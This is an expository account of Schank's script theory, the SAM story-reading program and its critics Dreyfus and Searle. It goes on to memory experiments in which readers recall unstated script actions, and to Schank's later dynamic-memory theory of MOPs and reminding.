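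The slots for a birthday party include the host, the clothes, the games, the food and the present. The present slot raises further questions, such as whether the host will like the present, where to buy it and how to pay for it. The kite in Jane's story fits the question of what the host would like, and the piggy bank fits the question of how to pay. Without the party, readers would have no reason to connect the two. Minsky proposed this account of the story but did not test it with a running program.

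### The restaurant script

Schank described a script as "a predetermined sequence of actions that define a situation". In 1975 he sketched the restaurant script from the customer's point of view; a cook or a waitress would need a different one. The table gives the roles and scenes from that sketch, and the props, entry conditions and results that he and Abelson added in their 1977 book.

| Part | Contents |
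|---|---|
| Roles | Customer, waitress, chef, cashier |
| Props | Tables, menu, food, bill, money |
| Entry conditions | The customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1, entering | The customer goes in, finds a table, goes to it and sits down |
| Scene 2, ordering | The customer gets a menu, looks at it, decides and tells the waitress |
| Scene 3, eating | The customer receives the food and eats it |
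| Scene 4, leaving | The customer asks for the bill, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and goes out |
| Results | The customer is no longer hungry and has less money; the owner has more money |

Schank wrote every step of the restaurant script in terms of a few basic actions, such as PTRANS for moving something from one place to another and ATRANS for handing over possession. Receiving a menu, tipping and paying are all cases of ATRANS. Each action also makes the next one possible. For example, a customer can't order before finding out what there is to eat. The order can vary somewhat. In a cafeteria the customer picks up the food, and in some restaurants the customer pays at the table, but Schank held that eating and paying define the script.

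He also gave a test for whether a script is in use, which is that writers can use "the" for things in the script that they have not mentioned before. In one of his examples, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless, and then asks "the waitress" to yell at "the chef" for him. The story has not mentioned a waitress or a chef, but they are part of the restaurant script. In another, John gets into his car, puts "the key" in, hears nothing and calls "the garage".

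The test shows that the reader can connect the waitress with the restaurant, but not that the reader had a waitress in mind beforehand. Clark's example of the chandeliers showed that "the" also works for things that are merely possible in a situation, so using it doesn't prove that they belong to a stored script.

### How SAM read a restaurant story

Schank and Abelson's group at Yale University wrote SAM (Script Applier Mechanism) in the mid-1970s to apply scripts to stories. The program had three scripts, for riding a bus, riding a subway and eating in a restaurant. In one of its shortest stories, John went to a restaurant, sat down, got mad and left.

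SAM first turned each sentence into Schank's notation. John's going to a restaurant matched the start of the restaurant script, so the program loaded it, and his sitting down matched a later step in the entering scene. Getting mad was not part of the normal sequence of events, but the script included some ways a visit can go wrong. In one of them, the customer gets irritated because no waiter comes to take the order. John's departure then matched a path that ends the script early.

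SAM could print a long version of the story with the missing steps filled in. In this version, John was hungry, decided to go to a restaurant, went to one, and sat down in a chair. A waiter did not go to the table, so John became upset, decided to leave, and left. The original story did not mention hunger or a waiter, and John could have been angry for other reasons, such as the prices or the sight of an old enemy at the next table. SAM printed the absent waiter as a fact because its script included that explanation.

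In another story, a hostess seats John and hands him a menu. He orders a lobster, gets it quickly, leaves a large tip and goes. SAM's summary was that John went to a restaurant and ate a lobster, and when asked whether he had paid the bill, it answered that he had. The story mentions neither eating nor paying. SAM's explanation for the tip was that John "probably" remembered the quick service.

The longest story anyone had tried on SAM took about eight minutes to process. John goes to New York by bus, chats with an old lady on the way and thanks the driver as he gets off. He takes the subway to a restaurant called Leone's, and a thief picks his pocket on the way. He eats some lasagna, finds that he can't pay, and has to wash dishes. The story has nine sentences. SAM's long paraphrase has forty-six, and adds details such as the bus ticket, the token for the subway turnstile, the chef who cooks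 the lasagna and the waiter who carries it to the table.

SAM treated the pickpocketing as an odd event, since nothing in the subway script led to it. When John could not pay, which broke a condition of the restaurant script, SAM looked back for an explanation and found the theft. It therefore did not count the missing money as another odd event. No sentence in the story connects the theft to John's inability to pay, but readers readily make the connection.

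These results show that a program with such scripts can supply steps that a story leaves out. They show much less about whether people share the knowledge in the scripts. SAM's designers described the scripts as what middle-class Americans commonly understand about such places, which allows that other people may understand them differently. The designers offered no survey to support this description. They also chose stories that suited the scripts, so SAM's success does not show how often ordinary stories follow a script so closely.

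### When no script fits

Many stories describe things that the reader has never seen happen. In one of Schank's examples, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant, so he decides to get some arsenic. Readers quickly suspect that he means to poison someone, though they surely have no script for becoming a supervisor. Schank pointed out that the story would be no harder to understand if John wanted to be king or president of the men's club. The reader recognises the general goal of gaining power and general ways of pursuing it.

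Schank called this kind of knowledge a plan, and worked out the details for a hungry bear in an unfamiliar wood, an easier case than office politics. To eat, the bear must find food, get to it and take it, and each step makes the next possible. If another animal controls the food, the bear can ask for it, give the owner a reason to hand it over, offer a favour or an object in return, steal it, threaten the owner, or overpower the owner. Which option it tries depends on factors such as whether the owner wants or fears anything and whether the bear is honest.

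The same options apply to many other goals. For example, someone can offer a thing in exchange for food, affection or votes. Schank therefore expected very few goals and methods to cover most plans. He defined some words this way, so that "rob" meant threatening someone to gain control of what they have. This definition includes the threat but leaves readers to infer the weapon.

Plans made the theory much less dependent on routine, but also harder to test. A script predicts particular events in a particular order. With plans, a reader who attributes a general goal to a character and knows half a dozen ways to pursue it can explain almost any action after it happens. A plan that fits a story is therefore weak evidence that readers used it.

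### Choosing the script and writing it down

A program has to select a script before it can use it. Schank gave the restaurant script headers, words such as "restaurant" and "diner", which activate it only when the story is about getting a meal. Hunger could also activate it. He saw that the word alone was not enough, since "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant" should not make a program expect a menu. But to tell whether a sentence is about getting a meal, the program must already understand something about the sentence, which is what the script was supposed to help with.

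In their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson responded to this problem by not bringing in the whole restaurant script until a story mentioned both a restaurant and another event from the script. This handles the fuel oil example, but the program would still wrongly apply the script to a story about a plumber who goes into a restaurant, sits down and looks at the menu while the water drains. People can make this mistake too, but they correct themselves as they read on. The rule makes mistakes less frequent, but the program also needs a way to undo them.

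The amount of knowledge required was a harder problem to solve. SAM's restaurant script alone took up about 64,000 characters, and it left out both hamburger chains and expensive French restaurants. The program could follow only one main character, and it could not represent a cook making lasagna while a wine steward pours the wine. A theory of everyday understanding would need scripts for many other situations, and most of the knowledge in Bar-Hillel's and Winograd's examples does not belong to any routine.

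One reply is to store patterns that cover many cases. Schubert considers the sentence "John observed a bird with binoculars" and a variant in which the bird has yellow tail feathers. Readers attach the binoculars to the observing and the feathers to the bird. Listing every such combination of words would be hopeless, but a program could learn that people see things with viewing instruments and that birds have feathers. The same two patterns would cover a warbler and opera glasses. Builders still have to obtain the patterns, and Schubert looked to large-scale knowledge acquisition to supply them.

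The difficulty of writing down commonsense knowledge is relevant to whether that knowledge consists of separate items that someone could write down, but it is not evidence that people lack the knowledge.

### Dreyfus and Searle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and in a long introduction to its second edition in 1979, that everyday understanding rests on skills that a list of facts cannot capture. People recognise a chair because they know how to sit, which depends on having a body that bends and gets tired, and on familiarity with floors, tables and what people do at tables. Anyone who tried to state all this as facts would need further facts about when each one applies, and then more facts about when those apply.

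Dreyfus asked how a program with a restaurant script would answer if asked whether the waitress wore clothes, or whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear. If it could not answer, he thought, its correct answers about ordering and paying were only tricks or lucky guesses.

A defender of frames can answer the question about clothes without adding a line to the restaurant script, because the script could draw on a general frame for people in public that includes clothes as a default. Dreyfus would then ask how the program would select the right general frame and determine when to drop the default. He argued that at some point people stop applying rules and respond to the situation in a practised way, but he had no experiment to show where that point lies.

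Language models now answer questions like these easily, though nobody gave them a list of facts about waitresses. They have no bodies, so answering correctly does not require one. Dreyfus's doubts about writing down everyday knowledge fact by fact have held up better. His account of skill also fits the claim that commonsense knowledge is tacit, since people who can do something well often can't explain how.

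John Searle's objection to Schank's story programs would apply even if a program had every fact it needed. His paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) disputes the claims that these programs literally understand stories and that they explain how people do. In one of his examples, a man is served a badly burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger will say that he didn't, and a program with a restaurant script can give the same answer.

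Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself alone with sheets of Chinese writing and an English rule book that told him which characters to send out when others came in, based only on their shapes. Without his knowing it, some of the sheets contained a restaurant script, others a story, and others questions about the story. If the rules were good enough, people outside would think the answers came from someone who read Chinese, but Searle would not have understood any of the story. A computer running the program does only what he does, so he concluded that running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

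One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the sheets, understands the story. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders accept this but say that the memorised rules would then support a second understanding in the same head, which Searle could not notice, an idea he found absurd. The two sides disagree about whether understanding depends only on how a system is organised and what it can do, or requires something more, which Searle thought the biology of the brain provides.

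Another reply is to put the program in a robot, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers through cameras and arms. Searle answered that the signals from the cameras would reach him in the room as more symbols to match.

Whether or not Searle is right, the hamburger story leaves out information needed to answer the question. Without the restaurant information in the sheets and the rule book, the answers from the room would be wrong. Searle's argument does weaken the step from a working program to a theory of how people read, because a system could give the same answers by a method that no reader uses. Finding out whether people store restaurant visits as scripts required studying people, and psychologists soon gave them stories like SAM's and asked them to recall what they had read.

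## Memory experiments: readers recall what the text never said

When SAM retold a story about a restaurant, it added steps that the story left out. If people read with the same kind of knowledge, they should sometimes remember steps that they never read. Psychologists tested this by giving people stories and later asking them what was in the stories.

### The War of the Ghosts

Bartlett looked for changes of this kind decades before anyone wrote a story-reading program. As Wagoner (2015) explains in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett had students, colleagues and other residents of Cambridge read a story twice at their normal speed. About fifteen minutes later they wrote down as much as they could remember, and they did so again at increasing intervals, in one case after ten years.

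The best-known of his stories, "The War of the Ghosts", came from a collection of Native American texts that the anthropologist Franz Boas published in 1901. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid. One man refuses because he might be killed and his relatives don't know where he is. The other goes, and during the fighting he hears a warrior say that he has been hit, but he feels nothing and thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts." He returns home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

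Bartlett wanted to see what educated British readers would do with a story whose events had no obvious rational order. They seldom recalled it accurately. They made the largest changes in their first recall, and their later versions kept the general shape of that one. Seal hunting became fishing, and canoes became boats. Place names changed and then disappeared, and readers often dropped one character's excuse that he had no arrows. They either left out what puzzled them or found an explanation for it. Many took the black thing that came out of the man's mouth to be his breath, and at least one took it to be his soul.

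One reader's version of the story, written after twenty hours and partly reprinted on the web page *War of the Ghosts*, is neater than the original. The man who stays behind refuses to go "on the ground of family ties", the canoe has become a boat, and when someone is injured there is a cry that the enemy are ghosts. In the original, the ghosts are the young man's own companions.

One reader told Bartlett that the story had at first seemed to involve something supernatural, but that deciding "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan made everything easier to follow. This reader made the change deliberately, while others turned seal hunting into fishing without noticing, which is better evidence that the knowledge is tacit.

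Such changes show that background knowledge affects what readers remember, but only some of them add something the text left unstated. The original text says that the men went to hunt seals, so a reader who remembers a fishing trip has replaced a stated detail. A reader who remembers one of the men getting into the canoe has added a detail that the text implies but never states. In *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024) counted these two kinds of change separately. They played a recording of the story twice to 114 Harvard students and asked them to write it down twelve hours later. The students wrote about 28 short statements each, about three of which were inferences like the one about the canoe.

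Bartlett printed series of individual recalls and described the trends he saw in them. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, reported that nobody had yet replicated his results. Several researchers had repeated parts of the work without success and concluded that his findings might not be replicable. Bergman and Roediger followed his procedure more closely, testing people after fifteen minutes, after a week, and, for as many as they could still find, after six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and distortions made up a growing proportion of what they recalled. After long delays, people also added new material.

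The intervals between tests seem to matter. When people recall even this story several times in quick succession, they tend to remember more each time, but after long intervals they forget. Bartlett warned in his chapter *Experiments on Remembering* that people who recall a story frequently soon settle on a fixed version, but that with long intervals the changes may go on almost indefinitely. He thought his results covered only part of the process.

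### Washing clothes

Bartlett's readers struggled partly because they lacked the background of the story's original audience. The psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson showed that a text about something familiar can be just as baffling. For *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding* (1972), they wrote a passage about a procedure without naming it. According to the passage, the procedure is quite simple and begins with arranging things into groups. One pile may be enough, depending on how much there is to do. Anyone who lacks the facilities has to go somewhere else, and it is better to do too few things at once than too many. Afterwards one sorts the things into groups again and puts them away, and eventually has to start over.

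The passage is about washing clothes. Bransford and Johnson told some listeners the topic before they heard the passage, some afterwards, and some not at all. The listeners rated how well they had understood the passage and then wrote down what they remembered. The researchers scored these recalls against a list of 18 ideas.

| When listeners learned the topic | Average comprehension rating (out of 7) | Average number of ideas recalled (out of 18) |
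|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the passage | 4.50 | 5.83 |
| After hearing it | 2.12 | 2.65 |
| Never | 2.29 | 2.82 |

Listeners who knew the topic in advance remembered about twice as much as the others, and learning it afterwards didn't help. Everyone in the experiment presumably knew how to do laundry, so the groups differed in whether they could use that knowledge while they listened. Those who couldn't use it understood little of the passage.

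Listeners who learned only after hearing the passage that it was about laundry did no better than listeners who never learned the topic. They could have guessed its content just as well as listeners who knew the topic beforehand, which suggests that guessing doesn't explain the benefit of knowing it in advance.

Bransford and Johnson wrote the laundry passage to be obscure, though, and hardly anyone would describe laundry without mentioning clothes. Their experiment shows that listeners can need unstated knowledge, but not how often they do. Because the researchers counted only ideas that were in the passage, their scores don't show whether listeners recalled anything it didn't say.

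In a companion experiment, the missing information was in a picture of a man serenading a woman in a tall building, with balloons holding his loudspeaker up to her window. People who saw the picture first recalled 8 of the 14 ideas in the passage, while those who saw it afterwards or not at all recalled 3.6. This result has less to do with commonsense knowledge, since people would not expect such a scene without seeing it.

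Researchers who gave both passages to undergraduates decades later got similar results. In one experiment, students who had the laundry title or the full picture recalled 59 per cent of the ideas, and the others recalled 42 per cent. The better-informed students also marked more accurately where on the page a particular sentence had been. In another experiment, better-informed students were more likely to remember which of four colours the experimenter's shirt had been (39 per cent against 27 per cent). Understanding a passage therefore seems to improve memory for the occasion as a whole, including details, such as the colour of a shirt, that no schema for laundry would contain.

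### What students say happens in a restaurant

A script lists events in order, so it makes more specific predictions than the laundry passage can test. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) tested Schank and Abelson's theory in seven experiments. They began with the theory's assumption that people in one culture have much the same scripts.

The researchers asked 161 Stanford students to list, in order, about twenty things people generally do in one of five situations: eating at a fancy restaurant, attending a lecture, shopping for groceries, visiting a doctor, or getting up and leaving for school. The wording of the instructions was critical. When the researchers asked for a completely common, boring story, students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures.

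The 33 students who described a restaurant visit mentioned 730 actions, and only four were actions that no other student mentioned. The doctor visit had the most such actions, 36 out of 528, but also the fewest students. When the researchers split each group in half, the two halves mentioned the same actions about equally often, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88.

The figure of four out of 730 means only that almost every action on one student's list also appeared on at least one other list. The researchers built each script from the actions that at least a quarter of the group mentioned, which gave them 22 to 25 actions. For a stricter list, they required between 55 and 75 per cent of the group to mention an action, depending on the situation. Six restaurant actions qualified: being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Students who forgot to write down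 that customers leave surely knew that they do, so the lists probably understate how much knowledge the students shared. But the students were all undergraduates at one university, so they had probably had similar experiences.

The lists also left out a lot. Students wrote that the customer eats his soup, but not that he dips his spoon into the cup, lifts it out and blows on it. Bower and colleagues attributed this to the conversational habits Grice described, which people seem to keep even when a researcher asks for the boring details.

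They also pointed out that people can list only what they are able to report. Their restaurant script leaves out how close the waiter stands when he takes an order. Traditional Japanese people, they wrote, rarely think to mention taking off their shoes before entering a Japanese restaurant, though a Western visitor notices it immediately. If some commonsense knowledge is this tacit, a survey of people's own lists will miss some of it.

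In the second experiment, thirty students read ten stories about routine activities and marked where each natural part ended, and they agreed closely. In a story about Diane's visit to the doctor, 17 of the 30 put a mark after her husband takes her to the doctor's office, and 22 put one after the doctor writes a prescription and leaves. Nobody put one after she checks in with the receptionist. Bower and colleagues concluded that people organise such a visit into scenes, such as waiting and being examined, rather than one long chain of actions. The wording may have contributed to the agreement, since new parts of Diane's story tend to begin with phrases like "when she arrived" or "finally".

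### The doctor and the dentist

For their memory experiments, Bower and colleagues wrote short stories that included only some of the steps in a script. In one, John feels bad and decides to see the family doctor. He checks in with the receptionist and looks through some medical magazines. The nurse comes and asks him to take off his clothes. The doctor is nice to him and prescribes some pills, and John goes home. The story never says that John arrived at the office or that anyone examined him. Another story, in which Bill goes to the dentist with a toothache, leaves out different steps. The table compares six of the steps.

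| Step in the script | John at the doctor's | Bill at the dentist's |
|---|---|---|
| The patient decides to go | Stated | Left out |
| He arrives at the office | Left out | Stated |
| He enters the office | Left out | Left out |
| He checks in with the receptionist | Stated | Left out |
| He looks at magazines | Stated | Left out |
| An assistant does the first checks | Left out (blood pressure and weight) | Stated (X-rays) |

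Eighteen students at California State University in Sacramento each read 18 stories of this kind in ten minutes. After a different task lasting twenty minutes, they had one minute per story to write down what they remembered, given its title. For some activities a student read only one story, such as the one about the doctor, and for others two or three, such as those about the doctor, the dentist and a chiropractor.

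Unstated script actions made up 19 per cent of what students recalled when they had read one story of a given type, 31 per cent when they had read two, and 28 per cent when they had read three. Bower and colleagues had no explanation for why a third story made no further difference.

Still, most of what the students recalled had been in the stories. When a story was the only one of its type, they recalled on average 3.03 stated actions, 0.80 unstated actions from the script and 0.39 others. Many of the others were summaries, such as "she heated some water" for filling a coffee pot and putting it on the stove. The researchers had asked students to give the gist of an event if they couldn't remember the exact words, so some of the additions may have been loose retelling.

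The fourth experiment tested recognition instead. Forty-five Stanford students read the stories, and half an hour later they rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read it) to 7 (very sure they had). When students had read one story of a type, sentences from the story averaged 5.46 and unstated script actions 3.91. Sentences that were false but plausible, such as ones that gave an action to the wrong person, averaged 1.71. The rating for unstated actions is just below the middle of the scale, so the students were unsure whether they had read them. That rating rose to 4.62 when they had read two stories of the same type and 4.81 when they had read three.

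Some of these errors could be mix-ups between stories. A student who thinks that Bill checked in with a receptionist may be remembering John. But the ratings also rose for actions that none of the stories had stated, from 3.49 with one story of the type to 4.75 with more than one. They rose from 2.73 to 4.73 for actions that were alike only in the part they played in the two visits. For example, a nurse weighing John and a hygienist X-raying Bill's teeth are both doing the checks that come before the main examination. Bower and colleagues noticed these different kinds of error only after they had collected the data. Few of their test sentences were of the last two kinds, and they wanted a balanced experiment to confirm the result.

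### Order, reading speed and interruptions

If people store a routine in a fixed order, they should have trouble remembering it in any other. In the fifth experiment, twelve students studied decks of cards, with one action on each card. Some decks described activities with a usual order, such as going to a movie, but had four cards out of place. Other decks described events with no usual order, such as those in a Veterans Day parade. The researchers then shuffled every deck and asked the students to restore the order they had studied.

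The students put a card back in exactly the right position half the time if it had been in its usual place, but only 18 per cent of the time if the researchers had moved it. For the decks without a usual order, the figure was 30 per cent. On average, the students placed the moved cards 48 per cent of the way back to where they normally belonged. An earlier attempt with fully scrambled decks had failed because students remembered that the actions were "all mixed up" and rebuilt the deck accordingly.

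The sixth experiment tested whether people use scripts as they read. Fifty-four students read stories one line at a time and pressed a button when they had understood each line. If reading about one action makes people expect the next, they should read a line faster when its action comes soon after the previous line's action in the script. The students took 2.60 seconds when the line gave the next action, 2.73 when the story had skipped one action, and 2.68 when it had skipped two.

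The difference was small and did not grow with the size of the gap. Robert Abelson and Lynne Reder had mostly failed to find the same effect in earlier, unpublished experiments. Bower and colleagues suggested that readers may expect only the next action, that some of the longer gaps may have sounded odd, or that the steps in a script may connect in more complicated ways than a simple sequence.

The last experiment tested what people remember when something interrupts a script. Twenty-four students read stories interrupted by obstacles, such as a menu in a language the customer can't read; errors, such as a waitress bringing the wrong dish; and distractions, such as a waiter spilling soup. The stories also contained irrelevant details, such as the type the menu was printed in. Students recalled 53 per cent of the interruptions, 38 per cent of the ordinary script actions and 32 per cent of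 the irrelevant details. They remembered obstacles and distractions better than errors, though the researchers doubted whether that pattern would hold for other stories.

### The critics and the defenders' answer

People in these experiments remembered things that a script predicts but the text never stated, and they had especially good memory for events that a script does not predict. A theory that can explain both results may be able to explain any result. *A critique of schemata as a theory of human story memory* (Thorndyke and Yekovich, 1979) raised this objection to schema theory in general. Thorndyke and Yekovich granted that the theory describes human knowledge plausibly and had accounted for many findings about how people understand, recall and summarise prose. But it included few detailed assumptions about the processes involved, so its supporters could fit it to almost any finding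 afterwards. They concluded that the theory had little predictive value and was untestable in its current form.

Alba and Hasher (1983), in *Is memory schematic?*, asked whether memory works as schema theorists suppose. In the typical version of the theory they put together, people select part of what they read, keep its meaning but not its wording, interpret it using what they know, and combine the results into a single memory. They argued that any theory of memory has to explain why people remember some things accurately as well as why they forget or distort others. They found that memories are far richer and more detailed than the theory suggests. The results from Bower and colleagues are consistent with this. When students read only one story of a given type, they recalled about 38 per cent of its stated actions but only about 7 per cent of the unstated actions in the script, assuming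 there were a dozen of those.

Bartlett's results include some very accurate memories. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, mention a woman who could still recall two of the names from "The War of the Ghosts" ten years after her first test, and a Swazi herdsman who could quickly give exact details of cattle transactions. They argue that Bartlett overstated his findings when he summarised them and that textbook writers have repeated the overstatement. In their view, his experiments justify only the claim that memory is usually more schematic than people commonly admit, not that it is always unreliable.

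Brewer and Nakamura defended schema theory by distinguishing two accounts of recall that Bartlett gave in his book. On his official account, a new experience changes the schema but leaves no separate record, so a person has to reconstruct the experience from general knowledge. Someone who has visited an office could then recall that it had a typewriter, but not that it was an Underwood. People can remember such details, so Brewer and Nakamura rejected this account.

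Brewer and Nakamura found another account in Bartlett's explanation of his actual data, in which recall combines a schema with a specific memory of the episode. This can explain why people remember the Underwood and why they remember books in an office that had none. Brewer and Nakamura say that almost all later schema theorists have adopted some form of this account.

This answers Alba and Hasher well, but it makes the problem Thorndyke and Yekovich raised harder to solve. If any recall can come from either source, a defender of schema theory can attribute accurate details to the specific memory and mistakes to the schema, whatever people remember. Brewer and Nakamura recognised this difficulty. Bartlett's subjects sometimes forgot details that didn't fit a schema, sometimes changed them and sometimes recalled them intact, and Brewer and Nakamura accepted that a schema theory must explain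 when each of these happens.

### While reading or at the test

Bower and colleagues made their theory specific enough to be proved wrong. They compared two models of how people remember a story that follows a script. In the Full Copy model, the reader fills in the whole script as she reads and marks the steps she read. For example, she records that John arrived at the doctor's office even though the story skips it. As the marks fade, she can no longer tell the steps she read from the ones she filled in.

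In the Partial Copy model, the reader records only the steps she reads. Reading also makes the matching steps of her general script more active, and the unstated steps slightly more active. When she is tested on a sentence, she first looks for it among the steps she recorded. If she doesn't find it, she checks the corresponding step of the script, and if that step is active enough, she concludes that she probably read the sentence.

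The Full Copy model can't easily explain why reading about Bill's visit to the dentist leads people to misremember John's visit to the doctor, because it assumes that readers store each story separately. The Partial Copy model can, because in it both stories activate the same general script. Bower and colleagues tentatively chose the Partial Copy model, although they called it "regrettably complex".

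Their choice complicates the idea that readers fill gaps in order to understand. In the Partial Copy model, a reader may not infer that John arrived at the office until a researcher asks about it half an hour later. The unstated action in her recall would then be a sensible guess about what the story must have said, not part of how she understood it. Recall and recognition tests can't easily distinguish inferences made while reading from those made during the test, because they measure only her final responses.

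Other experiments offer evidence that people use their knowledge while listening and also fill gaps during recall. Bransford and Johnson's listeners needed to know the topic while they listened, though their scores don't show which conclusions they drew. *Sociocultural mediators of remembering* describes an experiment in which twenty people worked in pairs to recall "The War of the Ghosts" after fifteen minutes and again after a week. It reports changes comparable to those that individuals make, and the partners' conversations included questions and deductions that helped to transform the story.

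What people do after hearing a story also affects how many inferences appear in their recall. In the experiment by Denis and colleagues, all the students heard the same recording. Those who slept before recalling the story for the first time made more inferences than those who had spent the day awake. Among the students who stayed awake, those who had already written the story down once, soon after hearing it, made more inferences than those who had not. People may add inferences later, or they may make them while listening and then forget some, and the counts alone can't show which.

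Uncertainty about when the students filled in the missing steps does not affect what the doctor and dentist stories show about how people organise their knowledge. Reading about one kind of visit changed what the students remembered of the other, and this was the confusion that troubled Schank.

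## Schank's dynamic memory: knowledge built from remembered episodes

Separate scripts for doctor and dentist visits could not explain why people confuse stories about the two. Schank was not surprised by the confusions, since most people have had them, and looked for a way to change the theory.

One repair would be a single script for visits to anyone in health care. But Schank had always held that scripts come from actual experiences, and this one would be an abstraction. It would also imply that nobody confuses a dentist's office with an accountant's. Schank doubted this, though he had no experiment to test it. A script broad enough to include accountants would contain almost nothing specific to dentists.

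Schank concluded that people have no dentist script, at least not as a ready-made list. He argued that any structure people use to process a story is likely also a structure in their memory. A reader who uses her knowledge of waiting rooms to follow part of a story also stores that part with that knowledge. People's memory errors are therefore a clue to the knowledge they used to understand the story.

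The argument is plausible, but the confusions don't prove that the memories are stored together. People can mix up two separately stored memories because their contents are alike, as they might mix up two telephone numbers. The Partial Copy model of Bower and colleagues, for example, explains the errors with a separate record of each story. Schank went further and proposed that the memory of a single story is split into pieces stored in different places.

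### Four levels of memory

Schank's 1980 paper divided memory for events into four levels.

| Level | What it holds | Example from visits to the dentist |
|---|---|---|
| Event memory | Particular experiences, at first in detail | Going to Dr Smith's office last Tuesday and having a tooth pulled |
| Generalized event memory | What experiences of one kind have in common | The dentist's chair, the light, the X-ray machine, the injection before the drilling |
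| Situational memory | What a wider class of situations has in common | People with a problem go to a professional's office, wait, get help and later receive a bill |
| Intentional memory | Goals and general ways of achieving them | Getting an organisation to take care of a problem |

The second level leaves out the waiting room because people know a great deal about waiting rooms that has nothing to do with dentists. Storing this knowledge separately under dentists, doctors and lawyers would be wasteful. Schank thought a sensibly organised memory would not do this, just as it would not record in fifteen places that George Washington was the first President.

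In Schank's example, a patient drives to the dentist and reads a copy of *Newsweek* with holes in all the pictures. The dentist cleans the patient's teeth and pokes him in the eye with the drill. The patient yells, and the dentist doesn't charge him. Later, the patient's memory of the magazine joins his other memories of waiting rooms, and he may forget which office it was in. He still connects the poke in the eye with dentists, because he used his knowledge of dentists to understand that part of the visit.

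Schank allowed one exception, for causally linked events. If something that happens in the waiting room affects what happens later, people should remember the two together. An experimenter could test this by comparing memory for two versions of a story, only one of which contains the causal link.

The boundaries between the levels are loose. Schank listed waiting rooms under situational memory but placed them in intentional memory a few pages later. Within a year he was using a different hierarchy.

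### Packets that share scenes

The main structures in the theory are memory organization packets, or MOPs. A MOP gathers similar experiences and supplies expectations about the next one. Schank thought that a visit to the doctor draws on at least five. One covers visits to professionals' offices, including the waiting room, and another covers contracts, which explains why a bill arrives and why the doctor can sue a patient who doesn't pay it. The other three are about finding a professional, using a service and fixing a problem. The doctor script contains only what is specific to doctors. People put these pieces together when they need them and do not store the result as a unit.

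Schank's *MOPs and Learning* (1981) distinguished more precisely between scenes and MOPs. A scene groups actions that have a common goal and happen at about the same time, and specific memories are stored in scenes. A MOP puts scenes in order, so that someone who has reached one scene can predict the next, but it contains no memories of its own. The MOP for air travel consists of checking in, waiting, boarding, sitting in the plane, getting off and collecting the bags.

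Schank's earlier airplane script included telephoning for a reservation and getting to the airport. He removed both, because a person could easily confuse a drive to the airport with a drive to see a friend who lives nearby. He kept scripts in a smaller role, as the particular form a scene takes in one setting, such as eating a meal on a plane.

The theory also had to explain how a listener uses several MOPs at once. Schank considered the remark "My drain pipe is overflowing." Someone might reply, "I know a good plumber," "I told you not to get such an old house," or "And with your mother coming to visit, too!" All three replies sound natural, which Schank took as a sign that the listener already has knowledge about repairs, home ownership and family visits active in her mind. But a reply can also sound natural because people connect it with the remark only after hearing it.

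### Reminding and learning from failure

The 1977 script theory did not explain how people acquire or revise scripts. Schank's book *Dynamic Memory* (1982) focuses on how this knowledge changes, and its main clue is the everyday experience of being reminded of something.

Legal Seafood was a restaurant in Boston where customers paid before they ate. Schank thought another restaurant with the same rule would naturally remind a customer of Legal Seafood. On his account, the customer arrives at Legal Seafood with ordinary restaurant knowledge, has to pay earlier than she expected, and stores the visit at the point where her expectation failed. When she has to pay early at a second restaurant, she reaches the same point and finds the memory of Legal Seafood there. She can then use the earlier visit to predict what will happen next.

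Fast food shows how a general structure could grow out of such memories. A customer who knows only ordinary restaurants is surprised at Burger King, where people order standing up and pay before sitting down. His first visit to McDonald's reminds him of Burger King, so he knows what to do. After a few more visits the reminding stops, because he now has a MOP for fast-food restaurants. Experiences that recur even more often, such as brushing one's teeth, blend so thoroughly that people can't recall single occasions. If commonsense knowledge forms this way, that would explain why people rarely know where they learned it, which fits the claim that it is tacit.

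People can also correct a scene, and the correction then applies wherever they use it. Schank imagined a customer who orders rudely in a restaurant and doesn't get served. When the same thing happens in a shop that sells car parts, he remembers the restaurant and looks for an explanation. If he works out that people don't like rude orders, he changes his general scene for ordering, which restaurants and shops share. He should then know to ask his wife politely to cook something. Schank admitted that finding the explanation is extremely complex, and that some people never find it.

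*Dynamic Memory* also proposed structures for episodes that have no setting in common, which Schank called thematic organization packets, or TOPs. He thought *West Side Story* reminds people of *Romeo and Juliet* because in both a couple pursue a shared goal against outside opposition. TOPs would let a reader understand an unfamiliar story by its pattern of goals, much as plans did in his earlier theory.

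Schank's examples of reminding are hard to weigh as evidence because they are occasions that someone noticed and thought worth reporting, and nobody counted the times a similar episode failed to come to mind. Schank also held that much reminding goes unnoticed. He argued that a customer who walks into a familiar restaurant is reminded of that restaurant, or she wouldn't know where she was, but it doesn't feel like being reminded. On this view, the lack of a reported reminding isn't evidence against the theory.

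### Programs that remembered what they read

SAM and similar programs discarded each story after processing it, but Schank's students at Yale wrote programs that kept what they read and changed as a result. Kolodner's *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (1980) described CYRUS, which stored events in the life of Cyrus Vance, the American Secretary of State, and answered questions as if it were Vance.

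CYRUS grouped similar events, such as diplomatic meetings, and recorded what the events in each group had in common. It then indexed each event by how it differed from the others. Most diplomatic meetings are with foreign diplomats, so that fact would not help find a particular meeting. A meeting with someone else would get its own index. Kolodner designed it this way so that the program, like a person, could find an event without checking every event in its category.

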